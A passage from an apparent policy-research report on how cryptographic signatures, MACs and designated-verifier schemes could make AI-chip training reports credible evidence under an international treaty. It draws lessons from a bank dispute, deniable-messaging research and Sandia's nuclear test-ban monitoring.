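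Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, gave expert evidence for Job, listing five ways the log could be wrong, including duplicate cards, a criminal who had learnt the card's key and a compromised authorisation server. David Baker, from the payment industry's trade association, answered that the industry had issued over 300 million chip cards without evidence of such a breach, and that a breach would have affected many customers at once. Murdoch accepted that these failures were probably rare but argued that the court still had to compare how well each explanation fitted this dispute. The judge thought that Job's side was avoiding that comparison.

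Judge Inglis found for Halifax. He cited the lack of known attacks and the circumstances of the withdrawals. They took place at machines near Job's home that Job himself used, and they stopped before he reported the loss. The judge concluded that Job had made the withdrawals, authorised someone else to make them, or been grossly negligent with his card and PIN. He also warned that, in a case without such circumstances, another court might hold the destruction of the original data against a bank.

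The case is poor support for the tag as evidence, since the judge decided it without seeing a tag. It does show the value of other evidence. The machines belonged to HSBC and NatWest, and the requests travelled over Link, a network shared by the banks, so Halifax could not have invented the withdrawals without contradicting other companies' records. Halifax's witness had seen Link's record but did not produce it. Job's case also did not depend on accusing Halifax of forgery. His side pointed to faults and criminals, and a large bank would have risked far more than £2,100 by fabricating withdrawals.

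Murdoch and Anderson (2014), in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, concluded that EMV does not produce adequate evidence for resolving disputes. They proposed five principles for designing systems that do, along with specific changes to EMV. *Why Dispute Resolution is hard* (2014), a commentary on these principles, gives the first as "retention and disclosure". Halifax did not meet the retention requirement because it destroyed the tags. Disclosure is harder, because revealing a shared key lets others forge tags too. A bank could limit the damage by cancelling the card first, but it would still have to show that it had not computed the disputed tag after the event.

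### Messages designed to be deniable

Some designers of messaging software wanted messages that can't be proved genuine to third parties, a property that is a weakness for a bank or an inspector. In 2004 Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer proposed Off-the-Record messaging, in which two people tag their messages with a shared key, so that neither can prove to anyone else what the other wrote. The software also publishes old keys so that anyone can forge tags with them. Signal and WhatsApp use successors to this protocol.

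Ordinary email often lacks this deniability. In 2016 WikiLeaks published about 58,000 emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and the campaign suggested that someone had doctored them. The senders had not signed the emails themselves, but mail servers, including Google's, had automatically signed messages as a defence against spam. Security researchers used those signatures to show that the signed messages were unaltered.

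If a leaked message has no signature, its alleged author can at least deny writing it. *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people accept such a denial. It asked 1,200 people in the United States to act as jurors in the case of a fictional governor accused of taking a bribe. The main evidence was a screenshot of a text message.

A first survey divided 600 participants among six versions of the defence. In one, the defence called the screenshot fake. In two others, cryptographers testified, in technical language in one and plain words in the other, that there was no cryptographic proof of who wrote the message. The remaining three described an invented messaging app that politicians supposedly had to use and that made it easy to create false conversations. One of these let participants edit a conversation themselves.

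Of the 100 people who received the bare denial, 66% thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and only 5% thought he probably had not. About 70% of participants across both surveys had made a fake screenshot or believed they could, so unfamiliarity with fakes does not explain this result. With each of the other defences, between 13% and 29% believed the accusation. The largest group in each case considered guilt and innocence equally likely, and nearly everyone who did so voted to acquit.

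A second survey of 600 people compared three of the defences. Participants who had tried the forgery tool were significantly more likely to believe the denial than those who had read the experts' plain-language testimony, but not significantly more likely than those who had only learned that the tool existed and seen one fake. Demonstrating forgery seems to persuade people more than explaining why it is possible.

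The experiment left out most of what people use to judge an accusation. In a pilot about a politician's leaked messages, the four participants struggled to decide because they wanted to know more about the politician's history and the political situation. Reitinger and colleagues moved the story to a courtroom partly so that judging on so little information would seem natural. Their participants were also younger and more liberal than the American public, and the verdicts did not affect a real defendant.

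Yadav, Gosain and Seamons argue in *Cryptographic Deniability* (2023) that deniability works only if society and the courts accept it, drawing on interviews and a survey of 664 people in the United States. In *Deniable Encrypted Messaging* (2024), Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues let users try altering messages and recommend letting people choose which conversations are deniable.

In practice, courts have paid little attention to the cryptography. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) examined 140 Swiss cases in which messages from chat apps served as evidence, and none of the courts considered deniability. Yadav and colleagues found that American judges also admitted such messages without question. *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court* (Leiken and Park, 2025) repeated the search for later cases and found no change.

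Leiken and Park think the judges are right about this, though computer scientists tend to think the judges have misunderstood. Witnesses can lie and anyone can forge a letter, so a court that refused all forgeable evidence would have almost none left. Under the American federal rules, a judge admits an item if a jury could reasonably find that it is what the presenter claims. For a chat, the owner of the phone usually testifies that the conversation took place. The witness risks prosecution for perjury, the other side can cross-examine, and the jury decides how much to believe.

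But Leiken and Park knew of no case in which someone had presented a forged transcript from a secure messaging app. So although the decisions show that courts accept deniable messages, they don't show how often courts would catch a forged one.

### Proof and evidence

*Cryptography and evidence* (Roe, 2010), Michael Roe's 1997 Cambridge dissertation, offers a way to reconcile the cryptographers with the courts. A mathematical proof cannot establish a fact about the world, such as whether two companies agreed on a contract. People settle such questions by combining observations with what they already believe, and they may be wrong. How much evidence is enough is partly a matter of policy. A community can demand stronger evidence before it acts if a false accusation would do great harm.

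A valid tag on a chip report shows only that the report came from either the chip or from I. T has to decide which using other evidence, such as power readings, H's behaviour, and I's record. The cryptographic argument is right about what the tag proves, but that does not mean T should ignore the accusation.

Roe also writes that, to deserve trust in a dispute, a record must be protected so that it "cannot be falsified by parties with a motive to falsify" it and so that anyone with a motive to destroy it cannot erase it. This condition applies to the whole system and the people in it. Roe notes that some shared-key systems can settle some kinds of dispute, while some uses of public-key cryptography do not provide non-repudiation. A MAC can be good evidence if the only people able to forge it have no reason to do so. But in the treaty example, the state that can forge the report is often the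 one that gains from an accusation.

Roe wrote about commercial transactions and assumed English-style common law, but he did not require that the evidence be presented to a judge. A victim of fraud might use it to claim on an insurance policy, for instance, and a state might use it to persuade an ally. Each audience can set its own standard, so a presenter that doesn't know whom it will have to convince should collect enough evidence to satisfy the most demanding audience.

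### What states lack

Corroboration works for states much as it did for Halifax. If a power company in a neutral country supplies the data centre and its records are consistent with 90,000 hours, I would need an accomplice at the company to make a false report match them. T can also consider I's past conduct. If international inspectors have confirmed I's last ten accusations, T has good reason to take the eleventh seriously, even though I could have forged it as easily as the others.

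Reputation is less reassuring when the stakes are unusual. A bank handles millions of similar payments, so a habit of inventing withdrawals would probably be discovered. A treaty may produce only one serious accusation in ten years. An inspector could report honestly for years, then forge a single report when it badly wanted sanctions, and its good record would make the forgery more believable. Baker's argument from 300 million cards has no equivalent for AI chips, because no system for monitoring them has a comparable history.

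States also lack many of the powers that make witnesses useful to a court. T usually cannot prosecute I's officials for lying or compel I to hand over its computers. H cannot cross-examine anyone unless the agreement provides for a hearing. Leiken and Park acknowledge that an opponent may fail to spot a forgery if the presenter had sole custody of the record, and an inspector's archive may be such a record.

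Forensic examination helps less with tags than with most forgeries. A forged letter may have the wrong ink, and an edited photograph may show traces of the editing, but a forged HMAC tag is identical to a genuine one. Investigators would have to look for traces of forgery on the computers that received and stored the report. Those computers belong to I, which could prepare them in advance or refuse access on grounds of national security.

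The relationship between the parties can make a report more or less believable. Leiken and Park give the example of a creditor who is believed when she confirms that she released someone from a debt, because saying so costs her money. By the same reasoning, a tagged report from I that clears its rival H is quite persuasive. If I and H are friends, even an accusation may be credible, because it would damage a relationship valuable to I. Neither reason applies to an accusation against a rival, which corresponds to a higher chance of forgery in the earlier calculation.

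H should not assume T will work this out unaided, given how badly the bare denial did in the mock trial. H could give a demonstration, as the more successful defences did, by having T's officials invent a report and watch a computer produce a valid tag for it under a test key. Diplomats and their technical advisers may need less persuading than survey participants, though the public in T's country might need more.

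### The SS-23 missiles

States can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it broke the rules. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate certain missiles, including the Soviet SS-23. Paula DeSutter, who headed the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, described a dispute over these missiles in The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

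In 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23 missiles on its territory. The United States had not known until then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them. Nobody needed cryptography to establish this, because a government that held the missiles had announced it. But none of the three countries was a party to the INF Treaty, which banned the missiles, so the Soviet Union had violated it only if it still "possessed" them.

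American officials obtained documents about the missiles and when the Soviet Union had given them to the three countries. In February 1991 the US government told Congress that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith by concealing the missiles. That finding did not settle who possessed them. The United States later found that each missile had a connecting section that would allow it to carry a nuclear warhead, which was relevant to whether the Soviet Union had really given up control.

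DeSutter's account is that of an American official, but the difficulty does not depend on which side was right. She argues that a verification regime needs clear definitions of its terms and of each party's obligations, as well as inspections. A limit on AI training could raise the same problem. Suppose a chip in H signs a report of 90,000 hours, and H accepts the figure but says a foreign company rented the chip and did the training. The signature would let T confirm the hours and the chip, but whether the hours count against H would depend on whether the agreement limits all training on H's territory or only training by H.

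## How did nuclear monitoring deal with the same problem?

In the argument over the SS-23 missiles, both sides accepted the facts but disagreed about what they meant. By then, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had spent nearly two decades working on how rivals could come to accept the same facts. They were preparing for a proposed treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, as host, would have seismometers in boreholes on its territory to detect underground explosions, and these would send their readings to the United States, the inspector.

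### What each side feared

According to Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), the host wanted to read everything the sensors sent, in case the American equipment transmitted more than the treaty allowed. The inspector wanted to be sure that the host could not alter the readings to hide an explosion. The usual military method of authentication could not satisfy both sides because it relied on encrypting the whole message. Simmons thought the seismic stations were probably the first application to need authentication without secrecy.

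In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. Public-key cryptography was not published until several years later, so they used a secret key shared by the sensor and the inspector. The sensor sent each reading unencrypted, along with a much shorter authenticator computed from the whole reading by repeated encryption. This was an early MAC, so the readings, like an AI chip's shared-key reports, could not convince third parties.

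The host could read the data, but the authenticator looked random to anyone without the key, and the American inspectors could have hidden a few characters of intelligence in it. They therefore handed over the key afterwards. The host recomputed the authenticators and, if they matched, could be satisfied that nothing had been hidden in them. To cheat, the inspectors would have had to find a key that turned a given reading into the message they wanted to send. The host would have had to work out the key from earlier readings and their authenticators in order to forge a reading. Simmons noted the irony that both sides were relying on the difficulty of the same calculation.

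The host had to take the authenticators on trust until it received the key. Sandia could shorten this period to roughly the round-trip time of a satellite link by using a new key for each short block of data and releasing that key soon afterwards. The delay could not reach zero, so the host always ran a somewhat greater risk than the inspector.

This did not make the readings convincing to third parties, because the inspector could still forge them, and so could the host once the inspector had released the key. Simmons pointed out that armies accept the same weakness, because a commander does not expect subordinates to invent orders from him. Armies also had a partial remedy. Each side kept the secret for one message in a sealed packet, and an officer whose packet was still sealed could show that he had not used the secret. An inspector could not use this remedy, because it would have to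 break the seal to check a report.

### A private key that the inspector knew

Public-key cryptography made the delayed release of keys unnecessary. In the next version, the United States would install a device with a private key next to the seismometer, and the package would erase the key if anyone tampered with it. The device would use the private key to encrypt each reading together with the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. The encryption hid nothing from anyone with the public key, but only someone with the private key could make a message that decrypted to a sensible reading with the right identifiers. The Soviet Union could hold each transmission in a buffer until it had decrypted the message and checked that it contained nothing extra.

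The United States, as the inspector, could still forge readings, because it had installed the private key and could use its own copy to sign readings of an invented explosion. A signature convinces a third party only if the inspector does not know the private key, so an AI chip would have the same flaw if the inspector generated its key, loaded it into the chip and kept a copy.

Simmons considered this version sufficient if the inspector would act alone in response to a violation. He gave the example of the United States resuming atmospheric tests in 1962 after what he called a Soviet violation of a moratorium the year before. But if the inspector had to persuade the United Nations or NATO, the host could dismiss any incriminating message as a forgery, and the inspector could not prove otherwise.

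### Channels in series

The designers considered making one private key from three parts, supplied by the host, the inspector and an arbiter, so that none of them would know the whole key. The scheme was logically sound, but the parties would have had trouble trusting the equipment. The designers decided instead that each of the three would build its own device, choose a private key that only it knew, and give the public key to everyone.

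Write x for a reading and S for encryption with a private key, with the letters I, H and A for the inspector, the host and the arbiter. The devices could then work as follows:

1. The seismometer passes x to all three devices.
2. The inspector's device computes c₁ = S_I(x).
3. The host's device computes c₂ = S_H(c₁).
4. The arbiter's device computes c₃ = S_A(c₂) and sends it to the instrument cabin at the surface.
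5. Anyone with the three public keys removes the layers in reverse order and recovers x.

If the inspector invents a reading x′ that shows an explosion, it can compute S_I(x′) but cannot add the other two layers. The inspector might instead build its borehole device to pass on a false reading, so that the other devices add their layers to it. The host can guard against this if its own device also receives the seismometer's data. That device can then decrypt c₁ with the inspector's public key and compare the result with x before adding its layer.

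In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, also from 1988, Simmons claimed four properties for such a system:

- The parties need not keep any of the data secret from one another at any time.
- No coalition short of all the parties can make an undetectable forgery.
- No party can, by acting alone, reduce the others' confidence that the data are authentic.
- An inspector can prove to arbiters and other third parties that the data are authentic.

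The third property guards against the host publishing its own private key after an explosion and saying that anyone could have made the incriminating message. The inspector would still have only two of the three keys, so the host could keep up its denial only by claiming that the arbiter had conspired with the inspector.

A larger conspiracy could still hurt an honest inspector. If the host and the arbiter both published their keys, the inspector could make all three layers, and outsiders would have no reason to believe the inspector. The inspector would still know which messages were genuine, because nobody else could make its layer. Simmons considered such a conspiracy improbable and noted that it would leave the inspector no worse off than under the earlier version, in which it could never prove anything to outsiders. Additional arbiters would make the conspiracy harder, since each would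 add a device and a key.

All four properties concern the data after the sensor has produced them. Simmons assumed that a suitable system for collecting the data already existed. If the host could shake the seismometer artificially, the three devices would authenticate a misleading reading. The host could also cut the cable or switch off its own device. The other parties would notice that the data had stopped, but this would not prove that there had been an explosion.

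The design requires public-key cryptography. Simmons wrote that each party must provide a "two-key authentication channel" and share its decryption key with all the others. If the devices used MACs, each party could use the shared checking keys to make tags and so forge all three layers. Simmons also devised codes that let an arbiter settle disputes without public-key cryptography, but the arbiter must keep secrets.

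The parties can use different algorithms, however. Breaking the inspector's algorithm would then do the same damage as publishing the inspector's private key, and the other two layers would remain secure. But three algorithms that all relied on the difficulty of factoring would fail together. The series could therefore survive the loss of today's public-key algorithms if the parties had another kind of signature to replace them, but shared keys would not work as a replacement.

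### Signatures in later treaty monitors

Sandia went on to build signatures into equipment. Draelos's *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a signing module that used a Motorola signal processor and plugged into ordinary industrial and personal computers. The prototype in *Authenticated In-Plant Process Monitor* (1993) used the module to monitor industrial processes, for possible use under treaties on dismantling weapons. It could record up to 16 quantities twice a second. It signed the data and sent them to a receiving station, which checked them before displaying them. Its enclosure showed whether anyone had tried to open it.

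The monitor's designers said that an inspectorate could pass on the readable data and the signature, confident that nobody could forge them. As with the borehole sensor, an outsider could share this confidence only if the inspectorate had no copy of the private key.

The monitor used the Digital Signature Standard, a US government standard that gave the host a new reason to worry about hidden messages. Simmons had discovered in the 1980s that authenticators could carry them. Under this standard, a device picks a random number for each signature, so the same reading has many valid signatures. A dishonest device could sign a reading repeatedly until the last bit of the signature matched a bit of secret data. Matching one bit would take about two attempts on average, and matching ten bits about a thousand. An AI chip could leak information about a host's models in the same way, so a host might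 insist on a scheme with only one valid signature for each report.

In 1996, as governments were completing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Sandia advised on the treaty's International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for multilateral treaties of this kind and for all critical stations in the network. With a shared key, every government that checked the data could also have forged them.

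Later that year Draelos recommended public-key authentication for commands to the stations as well, tamper protection for the sensors, and short-term storage of data at the stations. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* left open the problem that the treaty's international data centre might be a single point of failure. Signatures would let a government notice if the centre had altered a reading, but they could not recover one that it had lost.

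Signatures also required a way to manage the keys. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a public-key system that distributed trust using methods similar to those in industry. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* reported tests on new equipment and on adapted existing equipment.

By 1999 a station had to authenticate its data to be certified for the network. Sandia had already demonstrated signatures for seismic and infrasound stations, which send data continuously. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* extended the work to stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and send their results by email. Engineers signed the messages at the station with a plug-in cryptographic card and verified them at a data centre. They also tested signed commands, including one that made the station replace its key pair.

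### A seal that began with shared keys

Sandia did not choose signatures for its Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA), a battery-powered seal for containers of nuclear material under international safeguards. If someone opens the container, a loop of optical fibre breaks and the seal sends a message to the inspectorate. The message passes through the plant operator's network, and the inspectorate treats the operator as an adversary.

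*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why the first generation used shared keys. Public-key operations need more computation, which matters for a battery that has to last several years. Shared keys also allow simpler electronics, which are cheaper and may be easier to inspect for hidden features. An inspectorate that did not trust the manufacturer could take samples apart and compare them with the design.

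Each of these seals had one key for encryption and another for authentication. Staff loaded the keys into the seal by hand and then entered them into the inspectorate's computers. Anyone who stole both keys during the transfer could send false messages. Coram and colleagues called the seal's shared-key tags "digital signatures", a loose use of the term that could cause trouble in a treaty on AI chips.

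Each of the next three generations removed a weakness of the one before:

- **Generation 2** signed its messages. The seal generated its own key pair, kept the private key inside and erased it if it detected tampering. But it sent its public key to the inspectorate over the operator's network when it first connected, and the operator might replace that key with one of its own. Encryption made this harder, but the encryption key was still a shared secret that someone could steal.
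- **Generation 3** added a signing authority, a device under the inspectorate's control. While the seal was still in a secure place, the authority signed the seal's public key. An operator could no longer replace the key unnoticed, because it could not forge the authority's signature.
- **Generation 4** let the seal and the inspectorate agree on new encryption keys over the network. The inspectorate could give an old encryption key to the operator, who could then read past messages but not current ones. It could also give the operator the public key to check their signatures.

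Coram and colleagues argued for signatures mainly because managing many secret keys is laborious and risky. They did not mention persuading third parties, though the later seals are better suited to it. But the inspectorate controls the signing authority and could use it to certify a false key, so a suspicious outsider would want someone else to have witnessed how the real seal got its key.

Engineers have also combined the two kinds of key in one device, such as the "Red Box", a design for monitoring warheads (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014).

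### Sharing the approval of keys

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, studied an unnamed international organisation that did let several states share this task. It monitors the environment worldwide for contaminants that could harm a country's neighbours. Its members worried that a state might deliberately present an industrial accident in a rival country as hostile military activity. None of the members would let the organisation decide for them whether the data were genuine.

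The project began in early 1999. Its designers had each station sign its data as close to the instrument as possible. A government that received the data could check the signature, but it also had to know that the public key really belonged to that station. The members therefore shared control over which keys the organisation certified. The process had four steps:

1. A team at the station generates the key pair and watches the process.
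2. The observers send the public key to a key management centre in messages that they sign themselves.
3. Operators at the centre check the observers' signatures and other evidence that they were at the station.
4. If at least m of the n operators approve, the centre issues a certificate for the key.

Conspirators need m operators to certify a false key and n − m + 1 to block a genuine one. Suppose two rival blocs each supply three operators, a neutral state supplies a seventh, and m is 4. Neither bloc can then certify or block a key without help from the neutral operator or an operator from the other bloc.

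The designers had first considered threshold cryptography, which divides a private key among several people so that a minimum number must cooperate to sign. They decided it would be too complicated to operate at the stations. In some systems at the time, a small group could also forge a signature without the others' knowledge, or one dishonest participant could learn the whole key. Several governments also wanted to use the Digital Signature Standard, because its keys were meant only for signing and would not spread encryption technology that they restricted. No practical threshold version of that standard existed. The organisation therefore enforced the m-of-n rule through its procedures for issuing certificates.

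Sharing control in this way was burdensome. At least six contractors around the world worked on the technical specifications. Some instruments deep underground or under the sea could not produce a standard certificate request, so people at the site had to read out the public key and vouch for it. Checking the signatures from stations that transmitted continuously took a lot of computing power. Many staff found public-key cryptography hard to understand. Those who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, while the others tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit.

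When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. The system did not yet require several people to approve a command to a station, and the procedure for replacing old keys was only preliminary. Crawford and Chadwick called the system a qualified success, based on their own experience and on interviews. A survey of users was still under way.

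Crawford and Chadwick concluded that the authentication system did not create trust by itself. The system depended on existing arrangements, including stations in many countries, several scientific methods whose results could be checked against one another, and staff from across the member states. States that agreed to monitor AI chips would have to build such arrangements as well as the cryptography.

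### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

In Simmons's design, each party builds its own device, and all the devices receive the same reading from a separate sensor. An AI chip instead counts its own hours of training, and its manufacturer makes both the counter and the part that signs the report. Rival states could attach their own signing devices outside the chip, but these could confirm only what figure the chip had reported, not whether it was correct. Aarne and Petrie's design, in which each bloc supplies a security processor, is closer to Simmons's borehole system because each bloc has its own hardware at the point of measurement.

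States could also measure activity from outside the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties jointly vet devices that would intercept data traffic and record random samples of it. Several states could sign those samples and the power readings in series, much as Simmons proposed for seismic readings. The inspector would still have to work out from the traffic and power use how much training had taken place.

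The reasons for using shared keys in the first seal mostly do not apply to AI chips. A data-centre GPU draws hundreds of watts, so the energy for an occasional signature is negligible. Using a MAC would not make the chip easy to inspect either. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so inspectors could not take one apart and check it the way they might a simple seal. Ease of inspection is a better argument for a small device that monitors the chip from outside, which could be simple and still use signatures.

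A key in an AI chip may also be harder to erase. The borehole package and the later seals destroy their private keys when they detect tampering, but the fused key in an Nvidia GPU stays in place even when the power is off. According to Scher and Thiergart, it would be easy to check chips for tampering if the chips were designed from the start to reveal it.

Sending observers to watch each device generate its key is practical for a network of a few hundred stations, but a single data centre can hold 100,000 AI chips. A team that spent an hour on each chip would need about 50 years of full-time work. Observers could instead supervise the factory while it generates keys for many chips at once, but the manufacturer and the host state would have to admit them.

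The seismic network can also detect explosions at undeclared test sites, because the waves travel through the earth to distant stations. Signed reports from declared chips cannot reveal a secret data centre, because each chip reports only on itself. The hypothetical treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore combines required chip features with an inventory. States would give each advanced AI chip a unique identifier, tell an international organisation where it was, and keep data-centre chips at a limited set of places, such as factories, data centres and storage sites. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips that were at undeclared sites or lacked the required features.

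Baker and colleagues similarly propose that a verifier check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. They expect difficulty with chips already sold, although a verifier might be able to trace many of them.

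## Can designated-verifier signatures restore the evidence?

The test-ban stations and the later seals used signatures that anyone with the public key could check. Designated-verifier signatures also use public keys, but they convince only a recipient whom the signer has chosen. The basic kind does not help the inspector, I, convince the third party, T, because its definition requires that the chosen verifier be able to forge signatures. Some related schemes can convince T if the chip names T in advance or if the right party cooperates later.

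### The construction of 1996

*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) shows how Alice can prove a statement to Bob without enabling Bob to prove it to Cindy. Alice proves only that either the statement is true or she knows Bob's private key. Bob has kept his key to himself, so he concludes that the statement is true. Cindy learns nothing from the proof, because Bob could have used his key to make it even if the statement were false.

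In the treaty example, the chip is Alice, the inspector is Bob and T is Cindy. The signature then shows that someone made it with either the chip's private key or the inspector's.

Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime p. The chip has a private key x_C and a public key y_C = g^x_C, where g is a public number, and the inspector likewise has x_I and y_I = g^x_I. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out a private key from a public one. For a report m, written as a number, the chip computes s = m^x_C. Outsiders cannot tell from the public key whether s is correct, so the chip must also supply a proof.

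The proof relies on a trapdoor commitment, which fixes a number w without revealing it. The chip picks a random r and computes c = g^w · y_I^r. It can later open the commitment by revealing w and r, but it cannot find another pair that gives the same c. The inspector can find one because it knows x_I. For example, if we use unrealistically small numbers and set g = 2, p = 23 and x_I = 4, then y_I = 16. A commitment to w = 5 with r = 2 is 2⁵ × 16² = 8,192, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, so c = 4. The inspector can open the same commitment as w = 1 with r = 3, since 2 × 16³ is also 8,192.

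To prove that s is correct, the chip proceeds as follows:

1. It picks random numbers w, r and t and computes c = g^w · y_I^r, G = g^t and M = m^t.
2. It computes the hash h of c, G and M together.
3. It computes d = t + x_C · (h + w) and sends w, r, G, M and d along with m and s.
4. The inspector recomputes c and h, then checks that g^d = G · y_C^(h+w) and that m^d = M · s^(h+w).

The sum h + w serves as a challenge. Anyone who knew it in advance could choose d first and then calculate G and M to fit, without x_C. The chip cannot do this, because it must commit to w in c before it obtains h.

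The inspector can change w after it learns h, so it can forge:

1. It picks random numbers d, α and β and any s it likes, and computes c = g^α, G = g^d · y_C^(−β) and M = m^d · s^(−β).
2. It computes h as before.
3. It sets w = β − h and r = (α − w) / x_I.

Now h + w equals β, so both checks succeed. The commitment also opens correctly, because g^w · y_I^r equals g^α. The inspector can put "90,000 hours" in m and show T the result.

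### Why the inspector must be able to forge

The definition given by Jakobsson and colleagues requires this power. Bob is a designated verifier only if he can produce, without Alice, a transcript that Cindy cannot distinguish from one made with Alice's help. This must hold even if Bob gives Cindy all his secrets.

Later papers state it as a game. Renan, Gao and LeGrow (2025), in *A Compact Post-quantum Strong Designated Verifier Signature Scheme from Isogenies*, list six algorithms that a scheme must have. One of them, Simul, takes the verifier's private key, the signer's public key and any message, and returns a signature that passes verification. In the game, a coin toss decides whether an adversary A receives a real signature or a simulated one, and A guesses which it is. The scheme is non-transferable if

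Adv(A) = | Pr[A guesses correctly] − 1/2 |

is negligible for every adversary with realistic computing time. If T could use a designated-verifier signature to decide between H and the inspector, it would have won this game, and the scheme would have failed by its own standard.

*Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures* (Damgård, Haagh and colleagues, 2020) treats designated-verifier signatures as the general class of tools that, like a MAC, leave an outsider unable to tell which of two parties wrote a message.

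A chip also needs public-key arithmetic to make the 1996 kind of designated-verifier signature. A chip that can do this arithmetic can make an ordinary signature, which T can check. States would choose the designated kind to limit who can use a report as evidence.

### What changes compared with a MAC

The first improvement is in how the keys are stored. A MAC's secret key exists both in a chip and in the inspector's records, whereas in the 1996 scheme the chip holds the inspector's public key but not its private key, so opening one chip does not help H forge reports from others. The inspector needs only one key pair for all 100,000 chips in a data centre. It can keep the private key offline, because both equations for checking reports use only public values, but it must still guard that key, because a thief could use it to forge reports from every chip.

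Outsiders can also check the equations, so T needs no secret to establish that either the chip or the inspector made the report. This rules out forgery by a fourth state that wanted the treaty to collapse, provided that state had stolen neither key.

The signature also helps an innocent host. T can check H's copy of a 10,000-hour report immediately, whereas with a tag the inspector would first have to reveal the shared key. As before, H's copy is good evidence only if H cannot extract the chip's key. The inspector's copy of a 90,000-hour report is no better evidence than it would be with a tag.

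### The strong form

In the form described so far, T might still believe the inspector because of its reputation. Jakobsson and colleagues consider a verifier, Bob, whom everyone trusts never to forge a transcript, so a third party, Cindy, would accept any proof he had. To prevent this, they propose a stronger form in which the signer, Alice, encrypts the proof with Bob's public key, using fresh randomness each time. The encrypted proof looks like a random string to anyone else, and an honest Bob will not decrypt it for outsiders.

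In *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures*, Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003) built the restriction into the signature, so that nobody can check it without Bob. Researchers now usually also require that an outsider who sees a signature and the public keys of two possible signers cannot tell which one signed. With such a signature, an eavesdropper on the network in H could not tell which chip had reported.

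The strong form is worse for settling disputes because T can no longer check H's copy of a favourable report, so H again depends on the inspector. If the inspector published its private key to let T check, T still couldn't tell which of two possible authors had produced the report.

Some strong schemes are almost the same as a MAC. In the one by Renan and colleagues, the chip combines its private key with the inspector's public key, and the inspector combines its own private key with the chip's public key. Both get the same secret value, so they share a key that neither had to send to the other. The chip shifts this value by a random number, hashes the result together with the report, and sends the hash and the random number. The inspector repeats the calculation and compares the hashes, much as it would with HMAC.

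### If the chip names T in advance

A chip could produce reports that convince both the inspector and T. Jakobsson and colleagues described a simple way to do this for any number of verifiers. The chip multiplies their public keys together and uses the product in the commitment c. With two verifiers the formula becomes c = g^w · (y_I · y_T)^r, and opening c falsely requires the sum of the two private keys. The inspector knows it has not given its key away, so the report convinces it. The report convinces T for the same reason, even if the inspector passes it on months later.

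A fourth state could still suspect that the inspector and T had forged the report together. H could reduce that suspicion by contributing its own key, because a forgery would then also need H's help, and H could hardly claim that it had helped forge an accusation against itself. As in Simmons's borehole design, however, H could still publish its private key after a violation. Outsiders would then have to consider whether the inspector and T had conspired. T would not have to consider this, because its own key would still be secret.

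The parties would have to register their keys carefully. If T announced y_T first, a dishonest inspector could pick a number a and announce g^a / y_T as its own public key. The product of the two public keys would be g^a, and the inspector, who knows a, could forge signatures alone. The authority that registers keys can stop this by making each party prove that it knows its private key, because the inspector does not know the private key for g^a / y_T.

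Jakobsson and colleagues recommended such proofs for a different reason, to protect Alice's privacy. Bob could attack it by generating his key pair jointly with Cindy, so that each held half of the private key. Cindy would know that Bob could not have forged Alice's proof without her half, so the proof would convince her too. Or Bob could derive his public key from the hash of some phrase and show Cindy the phrase, which would persuade her that he had no private key. An inspector could secretly use either method to accumulate evidence against H, and states that wanted T to have evidence could openly agree to use the first.

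Damgård and colleagues set stricter requirements for signatures with several designated verifiers. Three of them are important here:

- **Unforgeability** protects the verifiers from one another. The inspector cannot make a report that T will accept as coming from the chip.
- **Consistency** means that if one honest verifier accepts a signature, all the others do. H cannot rig a chip to send a report that the inspector accepts and T rejects.
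- **Off-the-record for any subset** means that any group of the verifiers, including a group of one, can simulate a signature that looks genuine to outsiders, even if the group shows them its private keys.

T is then as sure of a report as the inspector is, and the two will agree on whether it is valid, which separate MAC keys for each state would not guarantee. But a state that the chip did not name learns less than it would under the 1996 method, because the inspector can deceive it without an accomplice.

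Damgård and colleagues wanted this result. They give the example of an official who reports a colleague's bribe to three journalists. If a forgery needed all three journalists, and the colleague knew that one had been unreachable the whole time, the colleague could infer that the signature was genuine. An inference like this would endanger the official, but it would help a council judge an accusation against H. A treaty might therefore prefer the older schemes, in which all the verifiers must cooperate to forge a signature.

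An unnamed state can still learn something about a report with T's help. If it takes the report from the inspector and then borrows T's private key before T and the inspector can confer, it can tell whether the inspector made the report alone. Damgård and colleagues show that no scheme can prevent this if it also stops verifiers from deceiving one another. In practice, the unnamed state would more likely ask T whether the report was valid and would have to trust the answer.

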